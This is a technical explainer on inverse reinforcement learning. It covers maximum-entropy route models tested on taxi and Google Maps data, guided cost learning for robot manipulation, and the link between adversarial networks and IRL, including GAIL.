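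The probability of each turn is its share of the sum. The direct road gets 0.368/0.553, or 67 per cent, and the road to M gets 33 per cent. A forward pass then sends traffic from S in these proportions and counts how much uses each road. Multiplying the counts by the road lengths and adding the results gives the expected distance needed for the gradient, 1.425 miles. Both passes go road by road, so the work grows with the size of the map and the length of the trips, not with the number of routes.

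Loops can make the sum infinite. If two loops lead back to the same junction, a route can repeat them in any order, any number of times, and Z is finite only if each loop has a cost above ln 2, or about 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues limited their application to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which excluded most loops and saved computing time.

The route model and the action model in Bayesian IRL can give different predictions from the same costs. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch. The route model gives each path a third of the traffic. The action model compares only the best continuation after each turn, so it splits the traffic evenly at the first junction, giving the separate path 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. This effect, called label bias, can make the best route less likely than a worse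 one if the best route passes through more junctions.

The route model also behaves awkwardly with the three equally good paths, sending two thirds of the traffic down the shared stretch just because that stretch later divides in two. If the two branches were really two sides of one dual carriageway, counting them as separate routes would be misleading and an even split would be more sensible. Which model is better therefore depends on whether people compare complete routes or decide turn by turn.

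### When the outcome of an action is random

A driver on a fixed road network can choose her route, but she can't choose whether a level crossing will be closed. Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method approximated the effect of such random outcomes by multiplying exp(−cost) for each trajectory by the probability of the random events along it. This approximation makes risky actions look too attractive.

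Suppose a road over a crossing costs 0 if the barrier is up and 4 if it is down, both equally likely, while another road always costs 1.5. The crossing costs 2 on average, so the other road is better. Under the approximation, the crossing gets a weight of ½e⁰ + ½e⁻⁴ = 0.51 and the other road gets e⁻¹·⁵ = 0.22, so the driver is predicted to take the crossing 70 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the crossing's weight comes from the case where the barrier is up, as though the driver could influence its position.

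Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by making each action depend only on what the agent has observed so far. Causal entropy adds up the unpredictability of the actions, each given the states and actions before it. Maximising it leads to a pair of equations that one solves backwards from the end:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]  and  V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

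The probability of an action is proportional to exp Q(s, a). We now average over outcomes before taking the exponential, so the crossing has weight e⁻² = 0.14, and the driver takes it 38 per cent of the time. If we replace the second equation with V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), we get the standard method for finding an optimal policy.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a trajectory, which measures its unpredictability, into one part due to the agent's choices and another due to the environment. Osa and colleagues call the environment's part "bonus entropy". A method that maximises the total entropy would favour policies that seek out unpredictable places, whether or not the demonstrator did. If the outcome of every action is certain, there is no bonus entropy, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019)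 notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are then identical.

The gradient is still the difference between demonstrated and expected features. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also prove that, among models that use only past information, theirs has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by log-probability. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five demonstration flights of 100 steps made by adding noise to a hovering controller. A controller based on the cost from maximum-margin planning performed poorly, because no cost had an optimal flight that matched the noisy ones. Measured by the true cost, the controller based on their model's cost did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

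*Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) presents the principle as a general technique for control problems and games in which information arrives over time. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to mean-field games, which model very large populations where each agent responds to the others' overall behaviour.

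### From Pittsburgh taxis to Google Maps

In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the route model on GPS records they had collected from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403. The map had over 300,000 road segments. The model's 22 features were the miles driven, broken down by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind.

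Each method received the start and end of a test trip and had to predict the route:

| Method | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action model, most likely path | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action model, lowest-cost path | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy route model | 78.8% | 53.0% |

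The route model's lead was statistically significant on both measures. Its lead was much larger over the fastest route than over the action model, so most of the benefit came from learning the costs, not from the choice of noise model. That choice mattered more for the predicted probabilities. On average, the route model made a driver's actual route nearly three times as likely as the action model did.

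Good route probabilities also help infer an unknown destination. If a taxi is heading west, its route so far would be an unlikely way to reach anywhere in the east, so Bayes' rule shifts the probability to western destinations. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion study using similar taxi data, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) predicted the next turn, the route to a known destination and the destination of an unfinished trip.

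*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the same approach to a road network with 200 million states. The Google researchers divided the world into regions and fitted a separate reward for each, using two weeks of navigation trips. Training the final model used 1.4 years of graphics processor time, spread over many machines. They said they knew of no larger published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

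Their 16 per cent improvement for driving is relative. The share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the driver's rose from 42.8 per cent, under an older system with hand-tuned penalties, to 49.6 per cent. An exact match is a strict test, because a driver may have had no strong preference between two similar routes. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some drivers were probably following the app's own recommendations.

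The researchers also compared the main models of the demonstrator in nine metropolitan areas. With the largest reward model, maximum-margin planning matched 46.8 per cent of driving trips exactly, the action model 49.9 and the maximum-entropy route model 50.1. With a simple linear reward, the figures were 42.4, 45.2 and 45.2. Allowing for noise raised the match rate by about three percentage points and using a more flexible reward raised it by four or five, but the choice of noise model made almost no difference.

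A hybrid model gave the best result, 50.3 per cent. It treats the first H steps like the route model, accounting for all possible paths, and assumes that the driver takes the best path after that. Setting H to 0 gives maximum-margin planning, 1 gives the action model and infinity gives the route model. The best value of H was 10, which also made training 70 per cent faster than with the route model. The researchers suggest that drivers may consider many options nearby and rely on approximations further ahead. But the gain in accuracy was tiny, and they used a lenient threshold for statistical significance, so this is weak evidence about how people plan.

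### The need for a known map and chosen features

All of these methods need to know where each action leads. A road network suits them because it has a finite number of segments with only a few exits each. For a robot arm with seven joints, even ten positions and ten speeds per joint would give 100 trillion states, and the robot may not know what happens when a plate touches a rack. Finn notes in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that early methods had to solve the whole planning problem within each reward update, assume a known environment, or both. When the environment is unknown, the alternative is to estimate Z from sampled trajectories.

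Errors in the map can also end up in the reward. The Google model included a separate adjustment for every road segment. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a street as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the street anyway, so the model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the mistake. This improved the recommended routes, but the adjustment did not represent a preference for that street.

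The other requirement is a list of features. The taxi model had no features for weather or time of day, so if drivers avoided a steep road only in winter, it could not represent the reason. Abbeel and Ng show that leaving something out does limited damage if its effect on the reward is small. At the other extreme, a separate feature for every state and action can express any reward, but then the learner cannot generalise from one street to the next. Choosing features between these extremes takes someone who already knows roughly what matters. Abbeel and Ng left open how to learn rewards that are not weighted sums of given features, and how to construct the features automatically.

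## Guided cost learning: fitting a neural cost in an unknown environment

Guided cost learning needs neither a map of the environment nor a list of features. Finn and colleagues kept the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory τ has probability exp(−c(τ))/Z, but used a neural network for the cost and estimated Z from motions the robot had made. The robot improves its motions while it learns the cost, because samples from a poor controller give a poor estimate of Z.

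### Estimating Z by importance sampling

The loss is still the average cost of the demonstrations plus ln Z. Importance sampling replaces the sum in Z with an average over trajectories drawn from another distribution q, called the background distribution:

Z = Σ exp(−c(τ)) = Σ q(τ) × exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) = E_q[ exp(−c(τ))/q(τ) ]

Each sample has a weight w = exp(−c)/q. Dividing by q corrects for how often the sampler produces that trajectory, so one that comes up twice as often counts half as much each time. With N demonstrations and M samples, the loss is approximately

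L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ_demos c_θ(τᵢ) + ln [ (1/M) Σ_samples exp(−c_θ(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ) ]

The estimate of Z is right on average for any q that gives every trajectory some chance of being drawn, but a single batch can be badly wrong. For the driver's three routes, with costs of 1, 2 and 3, the true Z is 0.553. Suppose the sampler takes the lowest-cost route 1 per cent of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Ten draws miss the lowest-cost route with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, and the estimate is then about 0.19. If one of the ten draws hits it, that draw gets a weight of 0.368/0.01 = 37, and the estimate jumps to about 3.8.

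The best sampler draws each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(−c). It draws the three routes 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time, and every draw has the same weight, 0.553, so even one draw gives Z exactly. But this sampler depends on the cost we are trying to learn, so it has to adapt as the cost changes during training.

### The gradient

Differentiating the loss gives

dL/dθ = (1/N) Σ_demos dc_θ(τᵢ)/dθ − (1/W) Σ_samples wⱼ dc_θ(τⱼ)/dθ,  where W = Σ wⱼ

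A gradient step lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, pushing hardest on the samples with the largest weights. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the demonstrated features minus the expected features, as in the earlier rule, with the expectation estimated from samples. For a neural network, backpropagation computes the gradient, starting from derivatives of 1/N at each demonstration's cost and −wⱼ/W at each sample's cost.

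A bad sampler makes this gradient misleading. At a cost of 1 point per mile, the model nearly matches the driver's mean of 1.4 miles, and the true gradient is only −0.025. If the samples contain only the routes of 2 and 3 miles, in equal numbers, the estimated mean is 2.27 miles and the gradient is −0.87. The learner then raises the cost per mile sharply, and with these samples it would keep raising it, because no cost per mile, however high, can bring the estimated mean below 2.

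### Earlier methods with simpler samplers

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used importance sampling to avoid needing a model of the environment. They looked for the distribution over trajectories closest in KL divergence to that of a baseline policy, while matching the expert's features to within a tolerance. The solution weights each trajectory's baseline probability by the exponential of its reward. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the response probabilities cancel in the importance weights and only the action probabilities remain.

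In a simulated 50 × 50 grid, their method learned a reward similar to the expert's after ten uniformly sampled trajectories. Maximum-entropy IRL with a transition model estimated from samples failed to learn the high reward at the goal. They also simulated ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. Starting from slightly perturbed human motions, a policy trained on the learned reward always caught the ball once the method had used 1,000 sampled trajectories. But the reward was a weighted sum of 290 hand-designed features, including whether the ball was in the cup.

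In *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013) sampled near the demonstrations instead. Their path-integral IRL assumes only that each demonstration is better than small variations on it, which a person moving a robot's arm can realistically achieve. They kept a linear cost and used a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Sampling nearby makes low-cost trajectories easier to find. But Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) point out in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* that such samples may not include enough bad trajectories to represent the rest of the task.

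Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces*, came closer to an adaptive sampler. After each fit, they found the best trajectory under the current cost and added it to the samples. Finn and colleagues went further and updated the whole sampling distribution. They also kept the importance weights, which Kalakrishnan and colleagues had suggested dropping, as had Aghasadeghi and Bretl. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes guided cost learning as an extension of the relative-entropy method in which policy optimisation under the current reward replaces the uninformed baseline policy.

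### Learning the cost and the controller together

The algorithm alternates between improving the cost and improving the controller, which is the policy that moves the robot:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one fitted to the demonstrations.
2. Run the controller on the robot a few times and add the recorded trajectories to a pool.
3. Update the cost network by stochastic gradient descent, using small batches of demonstrations and pooled samples.
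4. Improve the controller by one step under the new cost, using the latest trajectories.
5. Go back to step 2. After the last round, return both the cost and the controller.

Earlier methods solved for the best policy after every change to the cost, however small. On a real robot arm, this could take hundreds of runs each time. Guided cost learning takes a single policy step per round and uses the same runs to improve the policy and estimate Z.

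As the controller improves, it spends more time wherever the current cost is low. If the demonstrations also go there, they push the cost down while the controller's samples push it up, and the updates cancel. If the network has mistakenly given a low cost to some useless motion, the controller starts to produce samples of that motion, and the next update raises its cost.

### How the controller improves

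For the policy step, Finn and colleagues adapted a method that Levine and Abbeel had published in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*. At each time step t the controller sets the torques u to a linear function of the state x, plus some noise:

u = K_t x + k_t + noise

K_t and k_t can differ at every time step, so a five-second motion with 100 steps has 100 such rules.

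A policy step begins by fitting a linear model at each time step that predicts the next state from the current state and torques. It then runs a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from control theory, backwards from the end of the motion. With linear dynamics and a quadratic approximation to the cost, the cost still to come is a quadratic function of the state, so the best K_t and k_t have an exact formula. This is dynamic programming, as on the road map, but a quadratic function replaces the table of costs for each junction.

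The linear models are accurate only near the motions that produced them. LQR could return a controller that moves the arm somewhere else entirely, where the models are wrong. Levine and Abbeel therefore limit how far the new distribution of trajectories q can move from the old one:

minimise E_q[c(τ)] subject to KL(q‖q_old) ≤ ε

They enforce the limit by penalizing actions that the old controller would rarely have taken, and raising the penalty until the new controller is close enough to the old one. In guided cost learning, the limit also keeps the controller from fitting too closely to the first few versions of the cost, which are poor.

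They adjust ε by comparing the improvement the linear models predicted with the improvement the robot achieved. When the cost is changing too, Finn and colleagues measure both improvements with the previous version of the cost, because the controller was optimized to reduce that version.

Linear models can be used even for a task in which a plate suddenly hits a rack. When some runs touch the rack and others miss it, the fitted model averages the two cases in proportion to how often each occurred, which turns a sharp jump into a smooth change with more noise. To fit the models from only a few runs, Levine and Abbeel build a rough overall model from the data at all time steps and use it as a prior. This cut the number of runs they needed per step by a factor of four to eight.

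A controller that only minimised cost would settle on a single best motion, which would make it useless for estimating Z. Finn and colleagues therefore also reward entropy, so the controller minimises

E_q[c(τ)] − H(q) = KL(q ‖ exp(−c)/Z) − ln Z

Since Z does not depend on q, the minimum is at q = exp(−c)/Z, the ideal sampler. In the route example, always taking the lowest-cost route scores 1 − 0 = 1, while choosing routes in proportion to exp(−c) scores 1.42 − 0.83 = 0.59. With enough steps and a flexible enough controller, the policy would become the ideal sampler for the current cost. In practice the controller is Gaussian, so it can represent variation around one motion but not two quite different ways of doing the task.

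### Weighting samples from several controllers

Every round uses a different controller, and throwing away old runs would be wasteful on a physical robot. Finn and colleagues keep them all and treat them as draws from one mixture, whose density is the average of the densities of the k controllers so far:

w(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / [ (1/k) Σ q_κ(τ) ]

Suppose half the samples come from the poor route sampler and half from the ideal one. Their average probability for the cheapest route is 34 per cent, so a draw of that route has a weight of 0.368/0.34 = 1.1. If we had divided by the poor sampler's density alone, the weight would have been 37.

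Finn and colleagues also add the demonstrations to every background batch. The route example shows what goes wrong without them. If the cost per mile is θ and the samples contain only the routes of 2 and 3 miles, the first term of the loss is 1.4θ, but for large θ the estimate of ln Z falls roughly as −2θ, so the loss falls without limit as θ grows. They report that this often happened when batches were small.

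Adding the same demonstrations to the background batch keeps the loss from falling without limit. The estimate of ln Z then always includes the lowest-cost demonstration, so apart from a constant it cannot fall below minus that demonstration's cost. The average demonstration cost is at least as high as the lowest, so the sum of the two terms is bounded below. With one demonstration and one sample, equally weighted, this sum is the loss used for learning from comparisons. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, explain the same step in terms of coverage. Training lowers the cost of the demonstrations, so they are the most important trajectories to include when estimating Z.

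The demonstrations need densities too, but nobody knows the distribution that a human teacher draws from, so Finn and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to the demonstrated trajectories and use its density. This approximation would be doubtful if teachers performed the task in two distinct ways.

### The cost network and its two penalties

The cost of a state and its torques has the form

c(x, u) = ‖A y + b‖² + w_u ‖u‖²,  where y = f(x)

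The network f maps the state to learned features y. Training adjusts A, b and the network's weights, but the torque weight w_u is fixed in advance. The squared term cannot go below zero, and it is smallest where the features reach a learned target. At the start of training, the network passes its input through unchanged, so the learned cost starts as an ordinary quadratic in the state and becomes more complicated only as needed to fit the data. Finn and colleagues found that this starting point improved generalisation.

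In the simulated tasks, the networks had two hidden layers and between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, with only a few dozen demonstrations to fit them. Many different networks would fit the same demonstrations well. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, but some weights in a neural network may affect the cost far more than others, so a uniform penalty controls the cost only crudely. Finn and colleagues instead penalised the way the cost changes along a trajectory.

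One penalty discourages sudden changes in slope:

g_lcr = Σ [ (c_{t+1} − c_t) − (c_t − c_{t−1}) ]²

A cost that runs 10, 8, 6, 4 falls by 2 each time and has a penalty of 0, while one that runs 10, 3, 9, 4 has a penalty of 13² + 11² = 290. Such rapid variation is often a sign of overfitting and makes the cost harder for a controller to minimise. The penalty applies to both demonstrations and samples. It would be a poor fit for a task in which the right cost changes abruptly, though Finn and colleagues found slowly changing costs adequate for every task they tried.

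The other penalty applies only to demonstrations and discourages the cost from rising as the task proceeds:

g_mono = Σ max(0, c_t − c_{t−1} − 1)²

The penalty assumes that the demonstrator gets steadily closer to finishing, as someone putting a plate in a rack usually does. This assumption is much stronger than smoothness and does not suit a repetitive task such as walking. Finn and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging a strict decrease, but the formula they print penalises a step only if the cost rises by more than 1. Changing the minus sign before the 1 to a plus would make the formula match the description.

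These penalties supply knowledge that earlier researchers put into their features. A year later, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) listed domain-specific regularisation among the tricks that IRL with neural networks had needed.

### A test with a known answer

One can check whether the method recovers a known distribution before judging it by whether a robot succeeds. Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations of a simulated point moving to the origin, drawn from four known Gaussian distributions with different starting positions. They measured the KL divergence between the trajectories their method produced and the true distribution.

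The divergence, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 with the demonstrations' true densities and 273 with densities estimated from a fitted Gaussian. The approximation therefore made little difference here, but this was the best case for it because the demonstrations were Gaussian.

Dropping the importance weights gave about the right mean motion but far too much variation, as one would expect. If the sampler already favours low-cost trajectories in proportion to exp(−c), multiplying by exp(−c) again counts the cost twice, so the fitted cost is about half as large as it should be. In the route example, the fitted cost per mile would be about 0.53 instead of 1.06, and the model would predict a mean of 1.66 miles instead of 1.4. Leaving out the entropy term also gave about the right mean, but no variation, because the controller had collapsed onto one motion.

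### Simulated tasks

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative-entropy IRL and path-integral IRL on three simulated tasks: steering a point around 2D obstacles, reaching a target with a three-link arm among obstacles, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from controllers trained on a known cost, not from humans. Both earlier methods normally use linear costs, but the researchers gave them neural costs so that the comparison would mainly test the sampling.

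They measured performance by the peg's final distance from the target, averaged over four runs from each of four starting conditions. The hole was 10 centimetres deep, so a peg that ended more than 10 centimetres from the target had not entered the hole. Guided cost learning generally got the peg closer to the target than the earlier methods did, and drew only five new samples per round. Giving the earlier methods more samples generally did not help, because the extra samples came from the same fixed distribution and still missed the important motions.

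On the reaching and peg tasks, they also removed each penalty in turn, starting from either a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations, for a total of four settings. The smoothness penalty improved performance in all four, and without it the peg never entered the hole. The penalty on rising costs helped in three. The method's success on these tasks therefore depends on the penalties as well as adaptive sampling.

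### Dishes and almonds

The researchers taught the PR2 robot by guiding its arm through each motion. According to the appendix, they gave 20 demonstrations of the dish task at nine positions along a 43-centimetre rack. The robot then learned the cost while practising at a tenth position between them. The cost depended on the position and velocity of the gripper relative to the slot. A trial succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot.

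In the pouring task, the robot had to carry a cup of almonds upright to another cup and pour them in. The researchers gave 30 demonstrations, each with the target cup at a different place in a 28 × 13 centimetre area. The robot had to use visual features instead of being given the cup's position. A separate network had learned these features from 3,000 camera images recorded during the demonstrations. The researchers put 15 almonds in the robot's cup and counted how many were in the target cup afterwards. The "success rate" for pouring is the share of almonds transferred, averaged over two target positions, not the share of successful pours.

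| Task and type of cost | Relative-entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, jointly trained policy | Guided cost learning, cost re-optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The affine cost replaces the learned features y with the state, which makes the cost quadratic. Its failure at pouring suggests that the network's learned features helped with that task. A quadratic cost has a single lowest region, but pouring requires one orientation of the cup during the approach and a different one at the end.

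Guided cost learning used 90 runs on the dish task and 75 and 130 at the two cup positions, compared with 100 and 150 for relative-entropy IRL. These counts leave out any runs needed to optimise a cost after learning it. At five seconds each, 90 runs take seven and a half minutes of robot motion, plus the time to put everything back in place.

The large difference from relative-entropy IRL is consistent with the argument about samplers. But the paper does not give the number of test trials behind each percentage, so the precision of the figures is unknown. It does not compare the method with behavioural cloning, a comparison that would have been awkward because guiding an arm by hand records its path but not the motor torques needed to follow it. It also does not report how well the starting controller, which roughly tracked the average demonstration, performed before further learning.

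### Why the policy did better than the cost

With the finished cost alone, a new controller got about five almonds in 15 into the cup, against nearly 13 with joint training.

A cost that captures the purpose behind the demonstrations should be enough to produce the behaviour, but the finished cost for pouring was not. The loop corrects the cost only in states the controller visits. A new controller that starts elsewhere passes through states that neither the demonstrations nor the earlier samples visited, where the network's values are untested. If some of those values are too low, the controller will move toward those states, and the cost can't be corrected because its training has ended. In joint training, the next batch of samples would have exposed the error.

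Finn and colleagues suggest that practising on a new instance of the task also provides information about which factors separate success from failure, which the demonstrations show only in part. Another part of the gap may come from the controller's training. LQR with small steps can get stuck even on a good cost, so the 34 per cent does not measure the quality of the cost alone.

"Guided Cost Learning" concludes that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is reasonable for a robot that pours almonds at known positions, but each new cup position then requires the original demonstrations and another round of learning on the robot, which loses much of the expected benefit of learning a reward. The dish task is more encouraging, since the learned cost still worked when the policy was re-optimised for other slots. The network's inputs in that task were positions relative to the slot,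 so they changed little when the slot moved, whereas in pouring the network had to infer the cup's position from visual features.

### Raw pixels and the reviewers' doubts

Finn and colleagues also tried to learn the cost directly from camera images and failed, because the problem was "too underdetermined to succeed". Images differ greatly between demonstrations and the robot's own runs, particularly when a person guides the arm. A large network could presumably lower the cost of the demonstrations just by detecting the teacher's hands, and the robot would learn nothing about where to put the plate. Finn and colleagues suggested using computer vision techniques that make a network ignore such differences.

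ICML accepted the paper and published its three reviews. One reviewer objected to "deep" in the title because the networks had only two hidden layers, and doubted whether the gradient would work in larger networks. According to the appendix, the networks for the physical robot had a single hidden layer.

A more serious objection was that each component already existed and the paper did not make clear which ones were necessary. The reviewer asked whether putting a neural cost into one of the earlier methods would be enough. The published results are fairly strong evidence that it would not be for the tasks tested, since relative-entropy IRL with a neural cost scored 0 and 10 per cent. The same reviewer wanted a scientific justification for keeping a policy whose cost had failed, and asked whether the finding would hold on other problems. On the robot, the evidence for this finding comes from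 one task with two cup positions.

Another reviewer found the evaluation convincing but wondered whether alternating the two updates could trap them in a local optimum. The paper does not settle this. Fitting a neural cost is not guaranteed to reach a global minimum, as fitting a linear one is, and the samples used to fit it also depend on the cost. If the controller never visits a region, errors in the cost there may never be corrected.

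Scaling to longer motions is also difficult because the weights apply to whole trajectories. A trajectory's density is a product of one factor per step, so if one controller gives every action a probability 5 per cent higher than another controller does, it gives a 100-step trajectory a density about 130 times higher. A few samples can then dominate the gradient. Fu and colleagues found that a related method using whole trajectories learned very poorly for this reason, and they switched to single state-action pairs.

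### Learning robot rewards in 2025 and 2026

Roboticists still estimate Z from samples when they want a cost that people can read. Mehrdad and colleagues return to a weighted sum of explicit features and draw samples from an optimal-control solver, which finds the best trajectory under the current cost. They accept a change to the weights only if the solver's new trajectory comes closer to the demonstration in either features or cost. In three simulated obstacle courses, their method converged within two to six rounds, while path-integral IRL did not learn to avoid the obstacles. However, the solver needs a model of the robot. The demonstrations also came from the same solver with hidden weights, so a correct answer was among the candidates.

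Learning from images has also become practical in some cases. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, use demonstrations that show what happened but do not record the actions. Their robot learns to predict the results of its actions and chooses among plans using a learned reward and an estimate of future reward. Starting from scratch, it learned in under 40 minutes to pick up and place an object with 82 per cent success. Behavioural cloning reached 12 per cent with the same number of demonstrations, even though it had the recorded actions. Reinforcement learning reached 0 per cent with the same amount of practice, despite being given a reward.

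Other groups train a general reward model once and use it for many tasks. *RoboReward* (2026) and *Large Reward Models* (2026) both build on vision-language models, which take in images and text together. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys rewards based on how far a robot has got with its task. The penalty on rising costs similarly assumed steady progress. Some methods still learn from demonstrations of individual tasks. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns rewards from a few demonstrations, and *TaRL* (2026) uses demonstrations that include touch, which can show how gently to put down a plate.

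## Training the reward as a classifier between expert and learner

Guided cost learning lowers the cost of the expert's trajectories and raises the cost of the learner's. Training a classifier to tell the two apart has a similar effect. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a way of training such classifiers in order to generate realistic images, and by the end of 2016 two groups had connected it to IRL.

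### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator is a classifier that is trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples and gives each one a probability D of being real. Its loss is the average of −ln D over the real samples plus the average of −ln(1 − D) over the generated ones. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to reduce this loss and updating the generator so that its samples get a higher D.

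If a sample x has probability p(x) among the real data and q(x) among the generated data, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A sample twice as common in the real data as in the generated data has D = 2/3. In imitation learning, the demonstrations are the real data and the learner's policy is the generator.

### The equivalence with maximum-entropy IRL

An ordinary discriminator outputs D directly. Finn and colleagues pointed out that when the generator is a policy we can often calculate q, so the network only has to estimate p. They used the maximum-entropy model for that estimate:

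D(τ) = p̃(τ) / (p̃(τ) + q(τ)),  where p̃(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Z is now a single trainable number instead of a sum over all trajectories. An ordinary classifier already passes a score through a sigmoid to get a probability, so it needs little modification. Its score becomes −c(τ) − ln Z − ln q(τ).

The cost model fitted to the driver's three routes gives the shortest one a probability of 0.68. If the learner takes that route a third of the time, D = 0.68/(0.68 + 0.33), or about 0.67. For the other two routes, D is 0.42 and 0.19. The learner should therefore take the shortest route more often and the other two less.

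The proof of equivalence rests on three facts. Let m = ½p̃ + ½q be the estimated density of the mixed batch of demonstrations and learner samples. Apart from a constant, the discriminator's loss is

L = E_demos[c] + ln Z + 2 E_mix[ln m] − E_learner[ln q]

1. The best Z is an importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. Setting the derivative of L with respect to Z to zero gives Z = E_mix[exp(−c)/m]. Guided cost learning makes the same kind of estimate when it adds the demonstrations to its background samples.
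2. The cost gets the same gradient. Differentiating L with respect to the cost's parameters θ gives E_demos[dc/dθ] − E_mix[(exp(−c)/(Z m)) dc/dθ]. Guided cost learning's gradient has the same form, with m as the background density.
3. The learner has the same objective. If the generator minimises the average of ln(1 − D) − ln D, substituting the formula for D turns this into ln Z + E_q[c] − H(q). The learner cannot change ln Z, so it minimises expected cost minus entropy.

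The discriminator's gradient is equivalent to an estimate of the maximum-entropy gradient. Guided cost learning fits a Gaussian to estimate the density of the demonstrations, but this estimate uses the current model p̃ instead, which is wrong early in training. For example, if the cost is 0.6 per mile and the learner chooses evenly among the three routes, the discriminator's gradient is −0.11 even with unlimited samples, about half the exact value of −0.22. It still has the right sign, and both gradients are zero once the model matches the driver.

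When the learner also matches the expert, D is one half for every route. Unlike an ordinary discriminator, D has q in its formula, so a value of one half means that exp(−c)/Z = q, and the cost can be calculated from that equation.

### GAIL keeps the policy and discards the reward

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner that only needs to act should learn a cost. Their method, GAIL, compares policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps. No two policies share an occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert's policy.

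Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL and then reinforcement learning is an indirect way of matching the learner's occupancy measure (how often it visits each state and takes each action there) to the expert's. The cost rises where the learner goes more often than the expert and falls where it goes less often, until the two measures agree. If the cost function is unrestricted, the match is exact.

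An exact match isn't desirable with limited data, because it would forbid the learner from entering any state missing from the recordings. Restricting costs to weighted sums of features avoids this, and leads back to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, but then the learner copies the expert only if someone chose the right features. GAIL allows any cost that is negative everywhere, and adds a penalty that adapts to the demonstrations. The learner then minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the expert and the learner each are from the average of the two:

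JS = KL(learner ‖ average) + KL(expert ‖ average)

A classifier trained on single state-action pairs estimates this divergence. In each round, the learner runs its policy, the classifier takes a gradient step, and the policy takes a step to reduce its cost. The cost is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to "learner". As in guided cost learning, a KL limit keeps each policy step small.

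Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on the true costs. Each demonstration supplied about 50 state-action pairs. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, it matched the expert with every size of dataset, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, reaching for a target with a simple arm. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as ordinary reinforcement learning needed to train the experts from the true cost, which is a lot.

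GAIL's classifier cannot serve as a reward after training, for a reason Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*. If the learner already matches the expert but the classifier still rates some actions as more expert-like than others, the learner will move towards those actions and away from the expert. Training can therefore settle only when the classifier rates everything the expert does equally, at one half, and a reward that is the same everywhere cannot rank actions.

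Stopping training early doesn't help, because the classifier's scores then reflect only how the learner's choices differ from the driver's. Suppose the driver takes the three routes 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and training stops when the learner takes them 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the time. The best classifier then scores the routes 0.47, 0.67 and 0.50. A new learner trained on these scores would prefer the middle route, although the driver takes the shortest one most often.

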